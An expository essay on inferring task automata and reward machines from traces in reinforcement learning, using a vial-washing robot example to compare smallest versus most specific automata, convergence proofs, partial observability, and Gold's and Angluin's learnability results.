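# Conservative or smallest: choosing among learned task automata that steer an agent

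## Learning a task automaton from traces, and why several automata fit

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts (episodes) settles on a policy, a rule for picking actions, that earns as much reward as it can find. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state of the environment and the action just taken. In many ordinary tasks, it also depends on what happened earlier. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention food that earns a reward only if the diner's hands were washed earlier and have stayed clean since. If the agent's state leaves out the washing, two situations that look identical can earn different rewards. They also point out that if coffee earns a reward only after somebody has ordered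 it, an agent that overlooks the history may end up always making coffee or never making it.

Suppose a robot must prepare a vial by washing it one or more times, then filling it once, then heating it once. Its sensors report each wash (*w*), fill (*f*) and heating (*h*). An episode earns a reward of 1 if it completes this task and 0 otherwise. The sequence of events in an episode is its trace, and the shortest successful trace is *wfh*. The robot needs some memory of what it has done, because a full vial on the hotplate looks the same to its camera whether or not it has been washed.

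### An automaton as the agent's memory

A deterministic finite automaton is about the simplest memory that can keep track of a task. It has a finite set of states, one marked as the start and some as accepting, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of current state and event. It reads a trace one event at a time and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. The set of traces it accepts is its language. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives the textbook example of an automaton that accepts one *a* followed by any number of *b*'s. Because a finite automaton has finite memory, it cannot check that a trace has as many *b*'s as *a*'s when the number has no limit.

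The vial rule needs four states: start, washed, filled, done. A wash leads from start to washed, and further washes loop there. A fill leads from washed to filled, and a heat from filled to done, the accepting state. Any other event sends the trace to failure for good. Merrill draws automata with those failing arrows left out, and the same convention holds for every count of states below. (A strict definition would add one more state, a trap from which nothing escapes.)

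A task automaton reads a trace and determines whether the task is done. It is the simplest case of a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes as an automaton that changes state and gives rewards as events occur. In the paper's standard example, coffee delivery, the first state gives no reward, but picking up the coffee moves the machine to a second state, where delivering it is rewarded. A task automaton gives a reward of 1 on reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that someone has to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see how the program is built.

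To use the automaton, the agent keeps track of two things at once: the environment state $s$ (where the robot is, what the camera shows) and the automaton state $u$. The pair is a product state. When the agent takes action $a$ and the environment moves to $s'$, a labelling function $L$ reports which events just occurred, and the automaton's table $\delta$ gives its next state:

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = p(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{ if } u'=\delta(u, L(s,a,s')),\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

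The environment may be random, but the automaton's state changes deterministically, so the agent can always compute it from what it has observed. Over product states the reward again depends only on the present situation, so any standard algorithm applies. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the future reward that follows each action in each product state. After every step it moves the estimate slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')$, where $r$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A filled vial on the hotplate now has separate entries for "washed first" and "not washed", so the robot can learn to heat it in the first case and start over in the second.

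### When nobody has written the automaton down

All this assumes that the automaton exists. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) call that assumption unrealistic in many practical situations, because the structure of a task is often implicit and even a known reward can be hard to encode as a machine. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) describe writing the transitions by hand in robotics as laborious and prone to mistakes that lead to unintended behaviour. So a line of work since 2019 has the agent infer the automaton from its own experience.

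In Gaon and Brafman's version of the loop, the agent starts with no useful automaton and explores, storing the trace of every episode and whether a reward came. Once it has enough rewarded traces, it runs an automaton-learning program on all its stored traces and replaces its state space with the product built from the learned automaton. It then replays its stored episodes through the new automaton to get first estimates of $q$, and continues exploring. Xu and colleagues relearn only after a counterexample, meaning an episode whose rewards differ from those the current automaton predicts. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues likewise relearn whenever the current automaton misclassifies a trace.

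Suppose the vial robot's record holds nine traces. Of these, *wfh* and *wwfh* earned the reward, and the other seven (the empty trace, *w*, *ww*, *wf*, *wwf*, *f* and *fh*) did not. An automaton is consistent with the record if it accepts the two rewarded traces and rejects the other seven.

The vial record uses one label, "no reward", for both *wf*, which is one step from success, and *fh*, which can no longer succeed under the true rule. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, instead distinguish goal traces, dead-end traces (the episode has ended in failure) and incomplete traces, and they require the machine to classify all three correctly. The record is also assumed to come from accurate sensors. Parac and colleagues study the case where sensors make errors, and they warn that any error in detecting events leads to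 learning a wrong machine. The problem described next would remain even with perfect sensors.

### From the record to an automaton

The most literal automaton for the record is the prefix tree of its successes. It has one state for every beginning of a successful trace, with arrows from each beginning to those that extend it by one step. The traces *wfh* and *wwfh* give seven states: the empty trace, *w*, *ww*, *wf*, *wwf*, *wfh* and *wwfh*. The last two are accepting states. The tree accepts exactly the two recorded successes and has no arrow for a third wash.

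Most practical learners start from this tree and shrink it by merging pairs of states. Suppose a learner merges the state for *w* with the state for *ww*.

1. The wash that led from *w* to *ww* now leads from the fused state back to itself. That is a loop.
2. The fused state has two arrows for *f*, one to *wf* and one to *wwf*. An automaton may have only one, so the learner must fuse *wf* with *wwf* as well.
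3. The same problem arises one event later with *h*, and *wfh* fuses with *wwfh*.

The four remaining states are start, washed, filled and done. The automaton accepted only two traces before the merge, but now accepts infinitely many, such as *wwwfh* and *wwwwfh*, with any number of washes above zero. This one merge produced the true rule, either by luck or because the recorded traces were favorable. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) describes the forced follow-up merges as folding one subtree into another. Because of them, a merge that looks local can change whether the automaton accepts traces that end far down the tree.

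Recorded failures prevent some merges. If the learner instead merged the start state with the state for *w*, washing would become optional and the automaton would accept *fh*. The learner rejects this merge because *fh* is recorded as a failure. Without that trace, it would have made the merge.

A merge also needs no positive evidence that the two states belong together, only the absence of a clash. The usual procedure keeps merging until no more merges are permitted. On this record it would continue past the true rule and end with a three-state automaton that accepts *h* on its own, the heating of a vial that nobody has washed or filled. Gaon and Brafman add that the order of merging matters a good deal, since a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it comes, and that the algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they choose the order.

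In one set of their tests, the environment was a row of slot-machine arms, and the agent was rewarded for a particular sequence of pulls, such as arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. The agent that learned its automaton by merging eventually found the right one. Before that, it often used automata that had too many states or misrepresented the reward condition, and its average reward was lower while it used one of these.

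### What the record leaves open

Records often contain only successes. A technician who demonstrates vial preparation, for example, will demonstrate it correctly. The choice of automaton then lies between two extremes, which Bordais and Neider (2025) describe in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*. One accepts exactly the recorded successes, as the prefix tree does. The other has a single accepting state that every event loops back to, so it accepts every trace. Both accept every demonstration, but in Bordais and Neider's view neither offers any insight into the examples.

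The recorded failures rule out the second extreme, the automaton that accepts everything, because it accepts *fh*. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) notes something similar for a learner that watches an expert's choices instead of rewards, where one pair of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same place is enough to rule out the one-state machine. But an automaton that accepts everything except the seven recorded failures is still consistent with the record. With three kinds of event there are 121 traces of at most four events, and the record settles only nine. If episodes end on success, three more can never occur, and for every way of accepting or rejecting the remaining 109 there is a finite automaton that does so.

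The three traces that cannot occur do no harm. Xu and colleagues observe that several machines can encode the same reward because they differ only on sequences the environment never produces, and an agent loses nothing by using one rather than another. The traces that matter are those the agent could produce but has not, many of which rearrange familiar events. For example, in *wwwfh* the robot washes the vial once more than it ever has. In *fwh* it fills the vial and then washes it, which presumably rinses the contents away, and heats what is left. In *wh* it heats an empty vial.

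Four consistent automata disagree on them, as the table below shows. Each encodes a rule that a sensible person might have guessed from the nine traces. The last column gives the plan the agent would prefer from the start if each event takes one step and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Rule the automaton encodes | States | *wwwfh* | *fwh* | *wh* | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly *wfh* or *wwfh* | 7 | rejects | rejects | rejects | *wfh* |
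| One or more washes, one fill, heat (the true rule) | 4 | accepts | rejects | rejects | *wfh* |
| Wash and fill in either order, then heat | 5 | accepts | accepts | rejects | *wfh* or *fwh* |
| One or more washes, a fill if you like, heat | 4 | accepts | rejects | accepts | *wh* |

The last column shows how the choice of automaton affects the agent's behaviour. With the fourth automaton, the agent expects a reward of 1 after two steps from *wh*, worth 0.9 at the start, and a reward of 1 after three steps from *wfh*, worth 0.81. It therefore heats the empty vial, which is the optimal choice under an automaton that accepts *wh*, and no recorded trace contradicts that acceptance. With the third automaton, the two orders of washing and filling tie at 0.81, so an incidental detail, such as whether the filling station is nearer than the sink, decides whether the robot rinses its sample away.

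The first automaton, the prefix tree, never leads the robot to heat an empty or rinsed vial. But it has no arrow for a third wash, so after *www* the agent treats the episode as lost even though it could still win by filling and heating. An agent is conservative here if it does not act as though an unseen ordering were permitted or rewarded until it has evidence. Conservatism in this sense is a property of behaviour, not of the number of states. The true rule has three fewer states than the prefix tree and keeps the robot from *fwh* and *wh* just as well. The fourth automaton has exactly as many states as the true rule but doesn't keep the robot from those sequences.

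When Gaon and Brafman's agent replays its stored episodes through a newly learned automaton, consistency guarantees that the automaton accepts exactly when the agent was rewarded. This holds for all four automata above, so only a new trace can distinguish them. The rule used to choose one therefore determines what the robot does the first time it meets an unfamiliar ordering. That rule might favour the fewest states, the fewest accepted traces or some compromise, or it might just be the order in which a program tries its merges. It affects behaviour even if its author was thinking only of tidiness or computing time.

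Papers usually call the preferred automaton "minimal", but they use the word for two different preferences. Xu and colleagues mean the consistent machine with the fewest states, and they appeal to Occam's razor. Bordais and Neider, who also appeal to parsimony, ask for a language-minimal automaton. They consider automata that accept all the recorded successes and have at most a given number of states, and they want one whose language does not strictly contain the language of another. On the vial record, minimizing states gives three-state automata with infinite languages, while minimizing accepted traces with no limit on states gives the prefix tree's language, which has only two traces. Clearer terms would be "smallest" for an automaton with the fewest states and "most specific" for one whose language contains no smaller consistent language of the permitted kind.

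Shrinking an automaton without changing its language is a separate, harmless operation. In the prefix tree, the states reached by *wf* and *wwf* accept the same continuations, and so do the two accepting states, so merging each pair reduces the tree from seven states to five without changing which traces it accepts. Any two automata can be compared by number of states, but not always by specificity. The third and fourth rules in the table cannot be ranked by inclusion, because one accepts *fwh* but not *wh*, and the other accepts *wh* but not *fwh*. A preference for accepting less can therefore leave several candidates that differ on what the agent should do with the vial.

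## The case for the automaton with the fewest states

The usual argument for the smallest automaton is that it speeds up learning and is easier to read. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, write that minimal machines let an agent converge quickly on the best policy and help people interpret tasks whose reward structure is unclear.

A smaller automaton speeds up learning because the agent has less to learn. Without an automaton, the vial robot would have to base its actions on the whole history of the episode, and with three kinds of event there are 88,573 traces of at most ten events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues treat the automaton as a compact representation of such histories. The true vial rule reduces them to four states. Since the agent learns over product states, each automaton state adds another copy of the table of *q* values.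 With 100 environment states and 5 actions, the robot has 2,000 values to estimate under the true rule and 3,500 under the seven-state prefix tree. The prefix tree also grows whenever the robot succeeds in a new way.

Small automata are also quicker to search. Each of the nine arrows in a three-state automaton can lead to one of three states or be absent, so there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ ways to fill them in. For four states the number is $5^{12}$, about 244 million, and for seven it is $8^{21}$, about $9 \times 10^{18}$. A learner that starts with one state and works upwards can stop at the first size that fits, which is never larger than the true automaton because the true automaton always fits.

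A learner that picks the automaton with the fewest states will often pick a wrong one when the record is short, but the agent can correct the mistake by acting. A small automaton makes definite predictions about many unseen traces, and one episode that contradicts a prediction is enough to show that the automaton is wrong. The learner then adds a state if it needs one. Xu and colleagues developed an algorithm and a proof from this argument.

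### Act, compare, solve, relearn

Their algorithm, joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), begins with some initial machine and repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts for one episode. It keeps a separate *q* table for each machine state, usually takes the action with the highest value, and with a small probability $\epsilon$ takes a random one.
2. If the episode turns out to be a counterexample, its trace goes into the sample. The algorithm does not keep episodes that the machine predicted correctly.
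3. A solver finds a machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards of every trace in the sample.
4. The agent adopts the new machine, resets its *q* tables and carries on.

In the first step, the agent updates the table for the current machine state with the reward it received, and the tables for all the other machine states with the reward the machine would have given there. This sharing slightly weakens the argument from table size, because an extra state then increases computing time more than it increases the experience the agent needs. If the machine is wrong, the agent also updates the tables with rewards that the environment never gave.

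The third step takes the most computation. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They write a formula that has a solution exactly when some $k$-state machine fits the sample, and try $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The first solution specifies the machine's arrows.

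The nine vial traces are few enough to work through by hand. A one-state automaton cannot fit them, because its only state would have to reject the empty trace and accept *wfh*.

In a two-state automaton, the start state must reject and the other must accept. The traces *w* and *wf* earned no reward, so both must end at the start, the only rejecting state. Washing and filling therefore loop there. Since *wfh* succeeded, heating must lead from the start to the accepting state. But then the automaton also accepts *fh*, which is recorded as a failure.

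Three states are enough. Only one can accept, because if two did, the start would again be the only rejecting state, which leads to the same contradiction. The three states are therefore the start, a rejecting middle state and an accepting done state.

- The first wash must lead to the middle. If it looped at the start, *wfh* and *fh* would end in the same place.
- A second wash must stay in the middle. If it went back to the start, *wwfh* and *fh* would end in the same place.
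- A fill from the middle can go back to the start or stay where it is. If it goes back, heating must lead from the start to done, and the automaton accepts *h* alone. If it stays, heating must lead from the middle to done, and the automaton accepts *wh*.

So every three-state automaton that fits the record rewards heating a vial that nobody has filled.

The record does not determine all the remaining arrows. If the episode ends on success, so that arrows out of the done state don't matter, fourteen three-state automata fit the record. Six accept *h* but not *wh*, six accept *wh* but not *h*, and two accept both. Preferring fewer states does not help choose among them, and the solver returns whichever it reaches first. The true rule has four states, so it is not among the candidates.

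These counts depend slightly on how one draws the machine. Xu and colleagues put rewards on the arrows, so their machines need no done state and two states are enough for the vial record. The same reasoning applies, and the machine gives the reward for either *h* or *wh*.

### Why the loop settles

Xu and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. Apart from the random actions, the theorem needs episodes of at least

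$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1) - 1$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of states in the true reward machine.

The random actions give each available action a probability of at least $\epsilon$ divided by the number of actions in every environment state. Any sequence of events that can happen within an episode therefore has some chance of happening, and over unlimited episodes it will happen.

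The proof uses minimality to show that the learned machine eventually stops changing. The true machine determines the rewards, so it fits every sample, and the smallest consistent machine is never larger than it. The learned machine also never shrinks, because samples only grow. A smaller machine that fits the latest sample would have fit the earlier ones too, and the solver would have found it then. A machine refuted by a counterexample never returns, because that trace stays in the sample. There are finitely many machines up to the true size, so the learned machine can change only finitely many times.

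Suppose *h* and *wh* both enter the vial record as failures. By the argument above, no three-state automaton fits any more, so the solver moves up to four states. It will never go higher, because the true rule has four states. It may still pick a wrong four-state automaton, such as one that lets the robot fill the vial twice, and it will then need another counterexample.

The condition on episode length rules out a machine whose only remaining errors lie on traces too long to occur. Two automata with different languages always disagree on some trace shorter than the sum of their numbers of states. Xu and colleagues apply this fact to each machine combined with an automaton for the event sequences the environment allows. That automaton can need up to $2^{|M|}$ states, so the bound on episode length grows exponentially with the number of environment states, $|M|$. For ten environment states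 and a four-state machine, the bound is 10,239 steps. For one of their tests, on a grid of 9 by 12 squares, it is more than $10^{33}$ steps if each square is one state, while their episodes had 1,000 steps.

The theorem therefore describes a limit that the experiments do not come near. The experiments also replace the exact solver with a state-merging program, because the solver does not scale to large problems. Xu and colleagues say that the guarantee fails for this faster version, although the policies usually still converge to the best one. In a driving task, they did so within 100,000 steps. The final machine in a typical run of that task differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every event sequence that the roads allowed. The guarantee still holds with two other shortcuts, which are relearning only after a batch of episodes and carrying over the *q* table of any machine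 state that has an exact equivalent in the new machine.

Any learner that stays consistent with its sample, even one that memorizes it, will eventually stop meeting counterexamples, because episodes of a fixed length can produce only finitely many event sequences and every counterexample is a new one. Minimality, which Xu and colleagues call crucial to the theorem, is not needed for this, but it has two other benefits. The final machine is also correct on sequences longer than any episode, and the number of machines the learner can go through depends on the size of the true machine instead of the number of possible histories. The second benefit is likely to matter more in practice. If one of three events occurs at every step, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 steps.

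If we know in advance that the task needs at most $N$ states, any consistent machine with at most $N$ states can give the same result, with a somewhat larger bound on the number of episodes. The advantage of choosing the smallest consistent machine is that we don't need to know $N$.

All of this assumes that the same events always yield the same reward. If *wfh* yields 0.97 in one episode and 1.02 in the next, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. Corazza and colleagues point out that even when a consistent machine exists, it tends to grow very large, because the learner adds states to account for noise. They instead let each transition give a random reward. In their example, delivering ore to a market yields between 0.8 and 1.2. A machine counts as consistent if every observed reward lies within a known distance of the average the machine predicts. They then look for the smallest such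 machine and again prove convergence in the limit. The proof assumes that noise in one reward never completely hides another reward with a different average.

### Traces that failed and traces that stopped

ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, follows a similar loop but gives the learner more information about each trace. They first published a shorter account, *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019). Their main test is an office where a robot must, for example, fetch coffee and deliver it to a desk. If the robot steps on a decoration, the decoration breaks and the episode ends.

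Like Parac and colleagues' learner, ISA sorts traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete ones. The automaton must end in its accepting state after a delivery, in a rejecting state after a broken decoration, and in some other state after an incomplete trace. Incomplete traces prevent the automaton from reaching the accepting or rejecting state too early.

The arrows also work differently from those drawn for the vial so far. Each arrow carries a condition, such as "coffee but not desk", and if no condition holds, the automaton stays in its current state. A missing arrow therefore means that the event makes no difference, whereas in the vial drawings it means failure.

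The agent checks the automaton after every step. It ends the episode, stores the trace and relearns if, for instance, it has reached the goal but the automaton is not in its accepting state, or if two arrows apply at once. The learner, a logic program called ILASP, derives rules from examples. It tries automata with a few states and adds states until one fits. For a given number of states, it looks for the smallest set of rules that describes the arrows. Learning doesn't start until the agent has reached the goal once.

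In the tests, the agent trained on 100 random office layouts for up to 20,000 episodes each. The table shows the average number of traces the learner needed to reach its final automaton.

| Task | Goal | Dead-end | Incomplete | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 5.5 | 9.9 | 19.1 | 34.5 |
| Visit four places in order | 1.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 32.5 |

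These figures are good evidence that repair by counterexample can take little data and time. The number of goal traces is roughly the number of different routes to success, and the learner refines those routes mostly with traces of failed and interrupted episodes. Having fewer kinds of event also helps. When the researchers removed those irrelevant to the coffee-and-mail task, the learner needed 46% fewer traces and 92% less time. However, the tasks were small, and the tests allowed only automata without cycles (apart from staying in the same state).

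Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also prove that relearning happens only finitely often if the true automaton is among those the learner may consider. Each new automaton must be right on every trace that earlier ones got wrong, so the learner never returns to an automaton it has rejected, and it has only finitely many to try. This argument doesn't use the number of states, only that the set of permitted automata is finite.

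Finer labels might seem to help with the vial. Suppose the lab ends an episode as soon as the robot heats an unwashed vial. Then *fh* is a dead-end trace, and the other six unrewarded traces are incomplete. An automaton with only start, accepting and rejecting states can't fit these labels. Washing and filling would both have to leave it in the start state, and heating from that state would have to succeed after *wf* but fail after *f*.

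With one more state and no cycles, exactly one automaton fits. Washing leads from the start to the extra state, where heating succeeds, while heating from the start fails. Filling never changes the state, because *fh* would succeed if it led out of the start, and there would be a cycle if it led from the extra state back to the start. The ban on cycles breaks the tie, but it selects an automaton that accepts *wh*. The labels don't rule this out because no trace in the record heats an empty vial.

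ISA also has rules that stop the learner from considering the same automaton twice with its states renamed. These rules remove ties between automata that behave identically and speed up the search. They don't resolve a tie like the one between *h* and *wh*, where the automata specify different behavior for the robot.

### A correct reward machine with too little memory

More data would eventually correct each of the mistakes above, but it would not resolve an objection that Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues raised in 2019 in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. The objection applies when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

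In one task, three rooms open onto a hallway. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest correct reward machine has a single state, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. This machine predicts rewards perfectly but is useless as a memory, because an agent in the hallway needs to know whether it has pressed the button and whether it has already found one of the rooms empty.

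Under a different standard, a reward machine is perfect if the current observation, the machine's state and the next action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would. For the cookie task, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms but not known which, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room. The best policy for a perfect machine is provably also the best policy for the original problem.

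Testing this standard directly would require a model of all the agent's observations, which might be images, so they use a cheaper one. Let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of events that have ever come next after events $l$ in machine state $u$. The learner looks for the machine that makes

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log |N_{u_{i,t},\,l_{i,t}}|$$

as small as possible, where $i$ runs over the recorded traces and $t$ over the steps in each. A machine does well if few things can happen next in each of its states. Once it has a state for "the cookie is in the red room", for example, entering the red room and finding nothing drops out of the set. The number of states no longer decides the choice, but it still has an upper limit, which was ten in their experiments.

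This measure can miss events that change only the probability of an outcome. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a task in which a force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. Pressing the button makes the agent more likely to reach a cookie above it but doesn't change what is possible, so the sets stay the same and the learner may never add a state to record the press.

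In discussing Xu and colleagues' work, they say that looking for the smallest consistent machine makes sense when the agent can see everything, but would have limited use otherwise. The vial robot is a favourable case for the smallest machine. Its camera cannot tell whether the vial is clean, but washing affects the reward, so a correct reward machine must keep track of it. Suppose instead that the filling valve works only after the robot has pressed a switch in another room, and that the robot cannot see whether the switch has been pressed. The switch affects the reward only by making a fill possible. The smallest reward machine would have no state for it, so the robot could reach the valve without being able to tell why it doesn't work.

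### A second automaton for the surroundings

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, accept the objection but still prefer few states. In their example, an agent moves between a corridor and three rooms and sees only which of the four areas it is in. One room holds the key to a second, locked room with a toilet, and the third room has a sofa. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it sits on the sofa after reaching the toilet. If it sits down before then, the episode ends with no reward.

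The smallest reward machine has two states, "toilet not reached" and "toilet reached". It predicts every reward correctly but doesn't track whether the agent has the key. In the corridor, before reaching the toilet, the agent should go up to the locked room if it has the key and fetch the key if it doesn't. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, and the reward machine is in the same state.

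Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to history affecting both the rewards and what the agent sees next. They keep the reward machine for the rewards and add a transition machine, which has the same structure but predicts the next observation. In this example, the transition machine only has to track whether the agent has picked up the key. The agent then learns over triples of observation, reward-machine state and transition-machine state. There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 triples, which equals the number of real states in the environment.

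The same algorithm learns both machines. It adapts state merging, treating two states as incompatible if the same observation and action led to different results in them. It learns the transition machine first, then adds that machine's state to each recorded observation before learning the reward machine. Otherwise, a reward that depends on getting through a locked door can appear to depend directly on the history, and the reward machine gains states to explain the door.

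The paper shows this effect clearly on a randomly generated 25 by 25 grid. The full method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, from either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. Without the attachment step, the reward machine had 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000. Fifteen is close to 7 × 2, which suggests that the 15-state machine mostly duplicated the transition machine. If that machine is correct, it also fits the 1,000 traces, so the algorithm that returned 218 states stopped far from the smallest machine that fits. Merging programs are designed to produce few states, but they don't reliably find the fewest.

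Wu and colleagues also compared running times with two earlier methods, one based on hidden Markov models and the other on integer linear programming. On a 3 by 3 grid, their method took 1.3 seconds, the hidden Markov method 104 and the integer programming method 5.3. On a 4 by 4 grid, the times in the same order were 3.9, over 6,000 and about 5,500 seconds. On a 5 by 5 grid, their method took 56.1 seconds and both earlier methods timed out. In the 25 by 25 grid, an agent that used both machines learned the best policy. Wu and colleagues don't report how an agent with only the small reward machine would have done there, so the case that the second machine is necessary rests on the key example rather than a measured difference.

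Wu and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm finds the smallest correct machines only if the traces visit every state and use every arrow of the true machine. The traces must also contain evidence to distinguish any two histories that lead to different states. Wu and colleagues note that in practice the record only needs enough evidence to block wrong merges. The vial record doesn't meet even this weaker condition, since merging on it continues past the point where the machine matches the true rule. The method also requires an environment without randomness, and Wu and colleagues list its reliance on high-quality traces as a limitation.

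## The case for the most specific automaton: prefix trees and k-reversible languages

The learners in the last section relied on failures, but a technician who only demonstrates how to prepare a vial provides none. When all the demonstrations are successes, the smallest automaton consistent with them is always the one that accepts every trace, however many demonstrations there are. An old argument holds that a learner with only successes should prefer the automaton that accepts the least.

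1. Every example is a success. All it tells the learner is that the true language contains this trace.
2. Suppose the learner's automaton accepts everything the true rule accepts and some other traces as well. Every future example will then be a trace it already accepts, so no example will ever reveal the mistake.
3. Suppose instead that the automaton rejects a trace that the true rule accepts. Sooner or later that trace will turn up as an example, and the learner will know that it has to accept more.
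4. Accepting too little is therefore a mistake that later examples correct, and accepting too much can be permanent. So the learner should guess the most specific language, and enlarge it only when an example requires it.

Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) call this preference the subset principle and warn that it is easier to state than to follow. Their paper, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, surveys inductive inference, the theory of how a learner can infer a general rule from examples.

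The argument assumes that someone other than the learner supplies the examples and eventually shows every successful trace. A robot that collects its own successes might never try a trace that its automaton rejects. It would also see its own failures, which can reveal that its automaton accepts too much.

The conclusion also depends on which languages the learner may choose from. A regular language is one that some finite automaton accepts, and every finite set of traces is regular. If all regular languages are candidates, the smallest one that contains the demonstrations is the set of demonstrations itself, and the learner's automaton is the prefix tree. This tree never accepts too much, but it doesn't generalize beyond the demonstrations.

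### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) defines precisely what it means for such a learner to succeed. In Gold's model, a text for a language is an infinite sequence of its traces that includes each one at least once, in any order. The learner reads the text one trace at a time and makes a guess after each. It identifies the language if, on every text for that language, its guess eventually stops changing and is correct. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class. The learner does not need to detect when its guess has become final.

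The prefix-tree learner identifies every finite language. Once every trace in the language has appeared in the text, the tree accepts exactly those traces and stops changing. The learner identifies no infinite language, because its guess is still finite after any number of examples. The true vial rule allows infinitely many traces, so the learner can never identify it.

This failure is less absolute in practice because real episodes have a maximum length. If an episode can hold at most 20 events, the vial rule allows 18 successful traces, and the prefix tree is correct once it has been built from all of them. But if the robot's log also has a pause event *p*, which can occur anywhere before the fill and doesn't affect the task, there are 524,268 successful traces.

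The prefix tree identifies every finite language from successes alone, but by Gold's theorem, no learner can do this and also identify even one infinite language.

To see why, suppose some learner identifies all the finite languages and the vial rule. We show it *wfh* repeatedly. This is a text for the language that contains only *wfh*, so the learner must eventually guess that language. We then show it *wwfh* repeatedly until it guesses the language of those two traces, then *wwwfh*, and so on. The whole sequence contains every success under the vial rule, so it is a text for that rule. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it does not identify the rule.

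The regular languages include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify every regular language from successes alone. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), which restates Gold's results, adds that a learner can do so if it also sees labelled failures.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. The proof uses an adversarial teacher who waits for the learner to commit to a guess before moving on, which a technician is unlikely to do. Gold's criterion also requires the learner to find the whole language, while a robot might need only a few traces that work. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) reports a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on this easier task. For every countable collection of languages, including the regular languages, a learner can eventually produce new valid strings without ever identifying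 the language. This is almost no help to the vial robot, however, because it already has a working trace, *wfh*, and needs no others until something forces it off that path, such as an accidental third wash.

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) lists several other ways researchers have relaxed the model. Charikar and colleagues let the learner output a short list of candidates and count it as successful if the right language is on the list. Peng and colleagues add a record of the accepting machine's computation to the examples, which makes languages far more complex than the regular ones identifiable. In the vial example, this would be roughly like having the technician call out "washed" or "filled" during each demonstration, which would help the learner much more than a list of events alone.

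Without extra information, the learner needs a restriction on what it may guess. The same point comes up in debates about how children learn to speak. Johnson (2004) describes an argument that if children get no negative information, something innate must keep them from settling on a more expressive language than their own. Johnson notes that people disagree about what exactly Gold's theorem shows. For a robot, the restriction has to come from whoever designs the learner.

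### Restricting the candidates

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which restrictions are enough. Her condition uses a "telltale", a finite set of traces from a language such that no other candidate inside that language contains the whole set. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can guess the language without risking that a smaller candidate is the true one. Every language in an identifiable class has a telltale, and a class is identifiable if its languages all have telltales that a program can list.

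This gives another way to see Gold's theorem. If all finite languages are candidates, then so is any finite set of successes under the vial rule, such as *wfh* and *wwfh*. Every such set lies inside the vial rule, so the rule has no telltale. The rule is learnable only if the class leaves out some finite languages.

Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, proposed such a class. Call any beginning of a successful trace a history, and anything that completes a history into a successful trace a finish. A regular language is k-reversible if two histories that share their last $k$ events and have one finish in common always have every finish in common. In symbols, for all $x$, $y$ and every $v$ of exactly $k$ events,

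$$\text{if } xvz \in L \text{ and } yvz \in L \text{ for some } z,\ \text{ then for every } z':\ xvz' \in L \iff yvz' \in L.$$

The number $k$ is fixed in advance. With $k=0$, one common finish makes two histories equivalent, however different they are. The name "reversible" comes from running the automaton backwards. A language is 0-reversible if some deterministic automaton for it stays deterministic when every arrow is reversed and the start is swapped with the accepting state. The vial rule is not 0-reversible, because a wash read backwards from "washed" could lead either to "washed" again or to the start. Looking one event further back distinguishes these two states, since a wash can come before "washed" but nothing comes before the start, so the vial rule is 1-reversible.

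Among the k-reversible languages that contain the record, there is always exactly one most specific language, which is their intersection. If two histories with the same last $k$ events have a common finish in the intersection, they also have it in each of the original languages. They then share every finish in each of those languages, and so also in the intersection. The intersection is therefore k-reversible, and it lies inside all the others.

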